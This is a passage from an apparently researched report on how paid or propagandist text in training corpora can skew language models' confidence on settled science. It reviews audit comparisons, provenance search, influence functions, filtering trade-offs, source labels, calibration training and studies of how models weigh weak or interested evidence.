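An audit can get closer to a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open models that share a base model but were fine-tuned for different language communities. It tests them on ten Russian wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the narratives least and the Russian-oriented model rejected them most strongly. The base model's corpus cannot explain that difference, because all four models share it. The result also suggests that a model's intended language is not a safe guide to its slant.

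| Comparison | What stays the same | What a consistent difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, two kinds of user | All training | Its response to the user |
| One model, two system prompts | All training | The instructions |
| One chatbot, with and without web search | All training | Retrieval |
| Several assistants built on one base model | The original corpus | Later training |
| Two models trained with and without the paid text | Everything except that text | The paid text |

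Outsiders can make the first four comparisons with at least some models, but only the last comparison isolates a campaign's text. If a false claim persists with web search turned off, that would suggest the model learned it in training or made it up, but would not show which documents the model learned it from or whether anyone had paid for them.

An audit can still put an upper limit on the harm. If a chatbot without web search expressed as much confidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer as it did in similar findings that no industry had disputed, across many wordings and many kinds of user, any effect of the tobacco companies' text on its answers would have to be small.

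## Ways to detect and correct distorted training data

If a model is less confident about the harms of second-hand smoke than about similar findings, its developer still has to find out which documents, if any, caused the difference. The developer can search the training data for wording from the model's answers, estimate each document's influence mathematically, or retrain the model without the suspect documents. These methods differ enormously in cost, and only retraining directly tests whether the documents lowered the model's confidence.

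### Finding the documents behind an answer

The quickest method is exact-text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a tool that shows which parts of an answer from the open OLMo models appear word for word in their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Each lookup halves the number of places where a phrase could be, so about 42 lookups are enough to search all of this data.

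The tool finds the longest matching passages, keeps the most distinctive ones and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks these by how well they fit the question and answer. Processing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no GPUs. For most web documents, users can also see the original address, so a sentence from a trade association's site would be easy to recognise.

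Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on a hundred other pages, or the model may have put it together from common phrases. The tool also misses reworded text. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it did much worse than a rival method at tracing code passages longer than 15 tokens after the variables were renamed, because each new name broke the match. Rewritten versions of a press release would cause the same problem.

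Influence functions can in principle find documents that share no wording with the answer. For a document $z$ and an answer $q$, the score is

$$I(z,q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient for the document, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its prediction of that document, and $g_q$ is the gradient for the answer. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. It is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. A high score suggests that the model would find the answer less likely if it had never seen the document.

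Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores identify the right text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Even for facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. Most of the other sentences mentioned only one half. A search for the source of a model's uncertainty about the harms of smoking might therefore return many pages that merely mention tobacco.

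Removing the supporting sentences also had less effect than one might expect. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, and the one trained on the filtered text got 17.3%. The filtered model missed 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the full model got right, but it gained about 160 others, partly because the test was multiple choice. A model trained on less text about Warsaw was less likely to pick it wrongly as another country's capital. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each version only once, so training randomness may also explain some of the changes. The filtered model still got about 400 facts right without the sentences that most directly supported them. Removing a campaign's explicit claims might likewise leave some of the doubt in place, if a model can also learn it from attacks on the scientists involved.

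Retraining is still the best test of cause, but it takes a lot of computation. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 GPU-hours in total, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a related study of grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for checking attributions by retraining. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would need about 10,000 times as much as the largest model in Sindlinger's study. A developer would probably retrain small models first and repeat only the most informative comparison at full size.

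| Method | What a positive result shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-text search | The words are in the corpus | Seconds per answer, once the index exists |
| Influence functions | The document may have affected the answer | At least one pass through the documents |
| Retraining | The removed text affected the model | At least one training run for each set of documents |

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods on a closed chatbot. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody outside the company can tell whether an answer comes from the language model. Hidden instructions, filters and web search may have changed the answer, and the company can replace the model without notice. Developers of closed models can run the tests themselves because they have the training data.

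### Filtering before training

The simplest filter is a list of websites to leave out, like the one TildeOpen's developers used against Russian state propaganda. It works for a front group's own site but misses the same claims on other sites and in journal articles. Having a language model rewrite pages in cleaner prose would not help much, because most planted claims survive.

Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, suggest removing or giving less weight to medical pages that mostly cite low-impact journals, but they do not test this idea. This filter would not have caught the sugar industry's 1967 review, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, or pages that cite it.

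Filtering out all research with industry funding would remove a great deal of good medical research. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% of which had industry funding. But *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions, compared with studies that had no industry money. That is a good reason to discount favourable results from such studies, but not to delete them all.

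#### False alarms

Claim classifiers look at what a text says instead of who published it. On a whole web crawl they have to be extraordinarily accurate. If a share $\pi$ of documents is contrarian, and the classifier flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one document in 10,000 is contrarian and a classifier catches 80% of them. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary document in 112,000. Confirming an error rate that low would require reading several hundred thousand ordinary documents.

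Selecting documents on the right subject first makes the task much easier, but the remaining false alarms may do more harm. Many pages about smoking quote the industry's claims in order to refute them, and a classifier is likely to misclassify some of these pages as making the claims. The table uses invented numbers to show how a filter might treat 10,000 documents on smoking and cancer.

| Documents | Before | Removed | After |
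|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Quote a contrarian claim to refute it | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| All others | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |

The filter cuts the contrarian share from 2% to 0.4%, as the developer intended. But fewer than half of the documents it removes are contrarian, and it also removes 40% of the refutations. The filtered data would contain fewer of the industry's arguments and fewer explanations of why they fail. If a user repeated one of those arguments, a model trained on this data might answer it less well.

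#### Why fact-checking is not enough

Ferentinos and colleagues also suggest checking text against fact-checking services. This would catch falsehoods, such as a claim that the planet is not warming, but would miss most of the tobacco committee's pamphlets, which summarised real studies. Fact-checking usually assesses one claim at a time. FEVER, a widely used benchmark, labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. "A 1955 study found no link" would count as supported if the study existed and reported that result.

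Detecting selective text requires comparing the studies it cites with all the studies on the question. Suppose that a systematic review lists 20 studies, 15 of which found a link and five of which did not. An article cites exactly the five that did not. The number of ways to choose five studies from 20 is

$$\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$$

so the probability that someone choosing at random would pick those five is one in 15,504. This does not prove bad faith, because an article about why some studies find nothing would cite the same five. But if nearly every article on a website selected studies this way, the site would deserve a closer look. Systematic reviews already publish the lists of studies that such a check needs.

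#### Who decides what to remove

For any of these filters, someone has to decide which findings are settled, and that person may be wrong or have a conflict of interest. Source ratings have the same problem. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how much models trust particular news outlets, compares that trust with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. It calls the ratings contested and treats them as one professional standard rather than as the truth.

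Developers cannot avoid such judgements, since ordinary quality filters also favour some kinds of text, but they can make them easier to check by relying on grades that expert bodies have published. A rule that covers only findings with IARC's or the IPCC's top grade would apply to second-hand smoke but not to atrazine, where the evidence is limited, or glyphosate, where expert bodies disagree. The rule should carry a date, because the grades change. It would not cover obscure chemicals that nobody has graded, where manufactured doubt may do the most damage.

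The more serious worry is that a filter will remove honest dissent and make the model overconfident. A developer can test for this by measuring confidence on open questions as well as settled ones, since a test of settled findings alone would miss the problem. Suppose filtering raises the average confidence in settled findings from 85% to 97%. If confidence in claims that experts consider uncertain stays at 55%, the filter has probably worked as intended. If it rises to 80%, the filter has made the model more confident about scientific claims in general.

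### Labelling sources during training

Developers can label a text with its source instead of removing it from the corpus. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address before its text for most of training, then finished with unlabelled text so that the model would also work without addresses. This improved models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Users could also steer the models by putting an address before a prompt, and "wikipedia.org" made toxic output several times less common.

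The labels still worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so the labels' main role was to show which documents came from the same source. This is promising for countering manufactured doubt, because a campaign may publish through a dozen sites, each with its own address. A label naming the common funder would group their articles together.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with the web address of each document did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that quality scores can also speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. A simple "industry-funded" label might therefore be too coarse, and the name of the funder might work better. But these studies measured how fast models learn, not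 whether a label makes them rely less on a source's claims.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They marked some training text with one random tag and other text with another, and made the text with the first tag more useful for answering questions. In later training, the models made more use of new text with the first tag. A model might learn in the same way to discount text with a label that usually accompanies unreliable claims. This would work poorly for a company whose publications are accurate about everything except its own product, unless the labels also recorded the subject.

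#### Notices on papers

Funding statements and retraction notices already serve as labels for research papers, but they are often in the wrong place. Funding statements usually come at the end of a paper, too late to affect how a model predicts the paper's findings during training. Retraction notices are often on a separate page, which the model may never connect to the paper. Moving both to the top of the paper would at least put them where they could affect those predictions. If a long paper is split into pieces, each piece would need its own copy.

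Marking retracted papers would still be an incomplete correction. After the glyphosate review was retracted, an unmarked copy and many uncritical citations stayed online. Developers could match copies by title and publication number, but they would also have to decide whether to mark every paper that cites the review. Software can extract funders from the disclosures in published papers, but it cannot find undisclosed funders.

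An experiment with invented findings could measure how well retraction notices work. Researchers would train one model on papers with a notice at the top, a second on the same papers with the notice at the end, and a third on the papers without notices. They would then ask each model whether the findings are true. They should also include some accurate findings without notices, to check whether the notices make the models doubt every paper.

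### Correcting a model after training

Developers can train an existing model further on documents that state the evidence correctly. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false claims suggest that a few thousand documents can change what a model says, and true claims should be easier to teach. But training on true statements can correct a model's direct answers without correcting the decisions that depend on them.

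Adding accurate text is also less efficient than removing misleading text, at least if a model's confidence depends on how many documents support each view. In a corpus with 850 documents that affirm a finding and 150 that cast doubt on it, a developer could reduce the share of doubt to about 1% by removing 141 of those 150 or by adding 14,000 that affirm the finding. The real difference may be smaller if the new documents are added late in training, because recent training tends to have more influence than earlier training.

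Plenty of good text is available to add. Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-ModernBERT*, assembled 1.28 billion tokens of mainly academic climate writing, including IPCC reports. Further training on this collection raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 73.5 to 74.4, and training on climate pages from the web had the same effect. The tests included tasks such as sorting company reports by topic and did not measure the model's confidence in climate science.

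Corrective documents also make it especially important who decides what is correct, because the same method can teach a model almost anything. One safeguard is to include in each document, along with the finding, the grade experts gave the evidence and the date they gave it. A document about atrazine would then describe the evidence on cancer as limited, and a model trained on it could learn to hedge.

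#### Training for calibrated confidence

A different approach is to train the model to give better probabilities. Igoe and colleagues did this for biology with a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. If a model states probability $p$ for claims of which a share $q$ is true, its average reward is

$$R(p) = 1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$$

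The slope is $2(q-p)$, which is zero only when $p = q$. The model therefore gets the highest reward by stating the true frequency rather than exaggerating or hedging.

Always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, and the leading models had not clearly done better. Every trained version of a much smaller open model had a lower error than that in each of three areas of biology, and the best version's error averaged 0.177.

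This method corrects a model's general calibration more easily than its doubts about one subject, since calibration carried over to a new area of biology much better than skill at judging hypotheses did. A model trained on biology questions might learn that claims it rates at 80% should be true 80% of the time, without learning that the evidence on second-hand smoke justifies 99% confidence. The training should therefore include questions on the affected subjects.

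The training questions should also include some that scientists have not resolved. If every question had a settled answer, a model that could answer them correctly would get the highest reward by always giving a probability close to 0% or 100%. It could then do the same on unresolved questions.

Developers can also adjust a model's stated probabilities without retraining it, by fitting a curve that converts each one into a more accurate one. In the biology tests, this improved calibration nearly as much as further training. But it cannot remove differences in calibration between subjects. Suppose a model assigns 85% confidence both to its answers about smoking, which are always right, and to its other answers, which are right 85% of the time. A single curve has to convert both to the same probability.

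### Looking up expert assessments

A chatbot can look up the grade for a graded question instead of relying on its training data. Web search greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the IPCC sentences, probably because the model found their labels, which is what a user would want it to do. For cancer risks, a developer could connect the chatbot directly to IARC's list. The chatbot should still explain that the grade doesn't measure how dangerous something is.

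Most questions do not match an entry on an official list, so the chatbot also has to judge ordinary web pages. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a retrieved document's credibility from its similarity to the other retrieved documents, without human ratings. This improved accuracy by up to about 27% in its tests. The method works when reliable sources agree and errors are scattered, but a campaign repeats the same errors. If a search on an obscure chemical returned eight versions of a company's statement and two independent studies, the method would probably rate the company's statement as more credible.

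Ferentinos and colleagues suggest that it is safer in such cases to treat a subject as potentially unreliable when mostly little-known sources discuss it. A chatbot could then tell the user that it had found few independent sources, instead of picking the majority view. This rule would need a separate check for well-known companies and journals, whose pages would not look obscure.

### Whether models can discount weak and interested sources

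Filters and labels would matter less if models could recognise poor evidence unaided. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether they can, using invented workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source described a sound method but sometimes added impossible statistics. In one chat, it used 2,400 accounts to estimate that a company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, but a simple random sample of that size would give one about 3.5 points wide.

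When the six models were given this claim alone and told to review it, they identified the flaw in 95–100% of cases. They did less well on subtler flaws. In the chats, where no other source agreed with the claim, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Some models noted the problem in their written reasoning but still relied on the source.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check the statistics, which helped Claude Opus 4.5 distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more sceptical of both. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question, Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell about as much for valid statistics as for impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley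 conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, which fits the Sonnet 4.5 result but not the Opus 4.5 one.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They gave the models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. It was right on 92% of questions when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer and on 41% when none did. All the models did worst when the right answer was that the effect is uncertain. Telling them to consider the design and quality of each study did not solve the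 problem.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. The results support this, but the gap between 92% and 41% overstates the problem. The team used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study supported, so questions where it misread the studies would tend to land in the low-agreement group. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

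Igoe and colleagues' October 2026 study looked at how far each new result moves a model's estimate. Every model they tested changed its estimates more than the results justified. The open model before training was the worst, with changes about eight times too large. After training, one version's changes were close to the right size. A campaign that keeps producing weak studies would benefit from this overreaction if a model sees more of the campaign's studies than of anyone else's.

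None of these three studies measures how models respond to the funder of a study. MedEvidence records the certainty of the evidence and how far the studies agree, but not who paid for them. Igoe and colleagues mention conflicts of interest only as something their method could test in future. Pradhan and Goley varied whether a source, such as a bank analyst who had priced the company's earlier share sale, had a disclosed interest, but their main results average over this difference. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests whether models prefer newspapers, governments or social media when facts conflict, but a company-funded study can appear in any of these.

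Researchers could test directly, and at low cost, whether a study's funding source affects how a model judges its findings. They would write summaries of studies on invented chemicals, half of which find harm, and change only the funding statement to name a public agency, the chemical's maker or an unrelated company. They would then ask the model how likely the chemical is to be harmful.

The right response is not to discount everything the maker paid for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studies reach the following conclusions.

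| Funder | Finds no harm if the chemical is harmful | Finds no harm if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 20% | 80% |
| The maker | 70% | 95% |

A finding of no harm from the agency multiplies the odds that the chemical is harmless by 80/20, or 4, while the same finding from the maker multiplies them by only 95/70, or about 1.4. A finding of harm from the agency multiplies the odds of harm by 80/20, or 4, but one from the maker multiplies them by 30/5, or 6, because the maker's studies rarely find harm when there is none. A model that weighed funding sensibly would therefore give the maker's study less weight than the agency's when it finds no harm and more weight when it finds harm. Discounting both results because of the company's name would ignore its incentive to find no harm.
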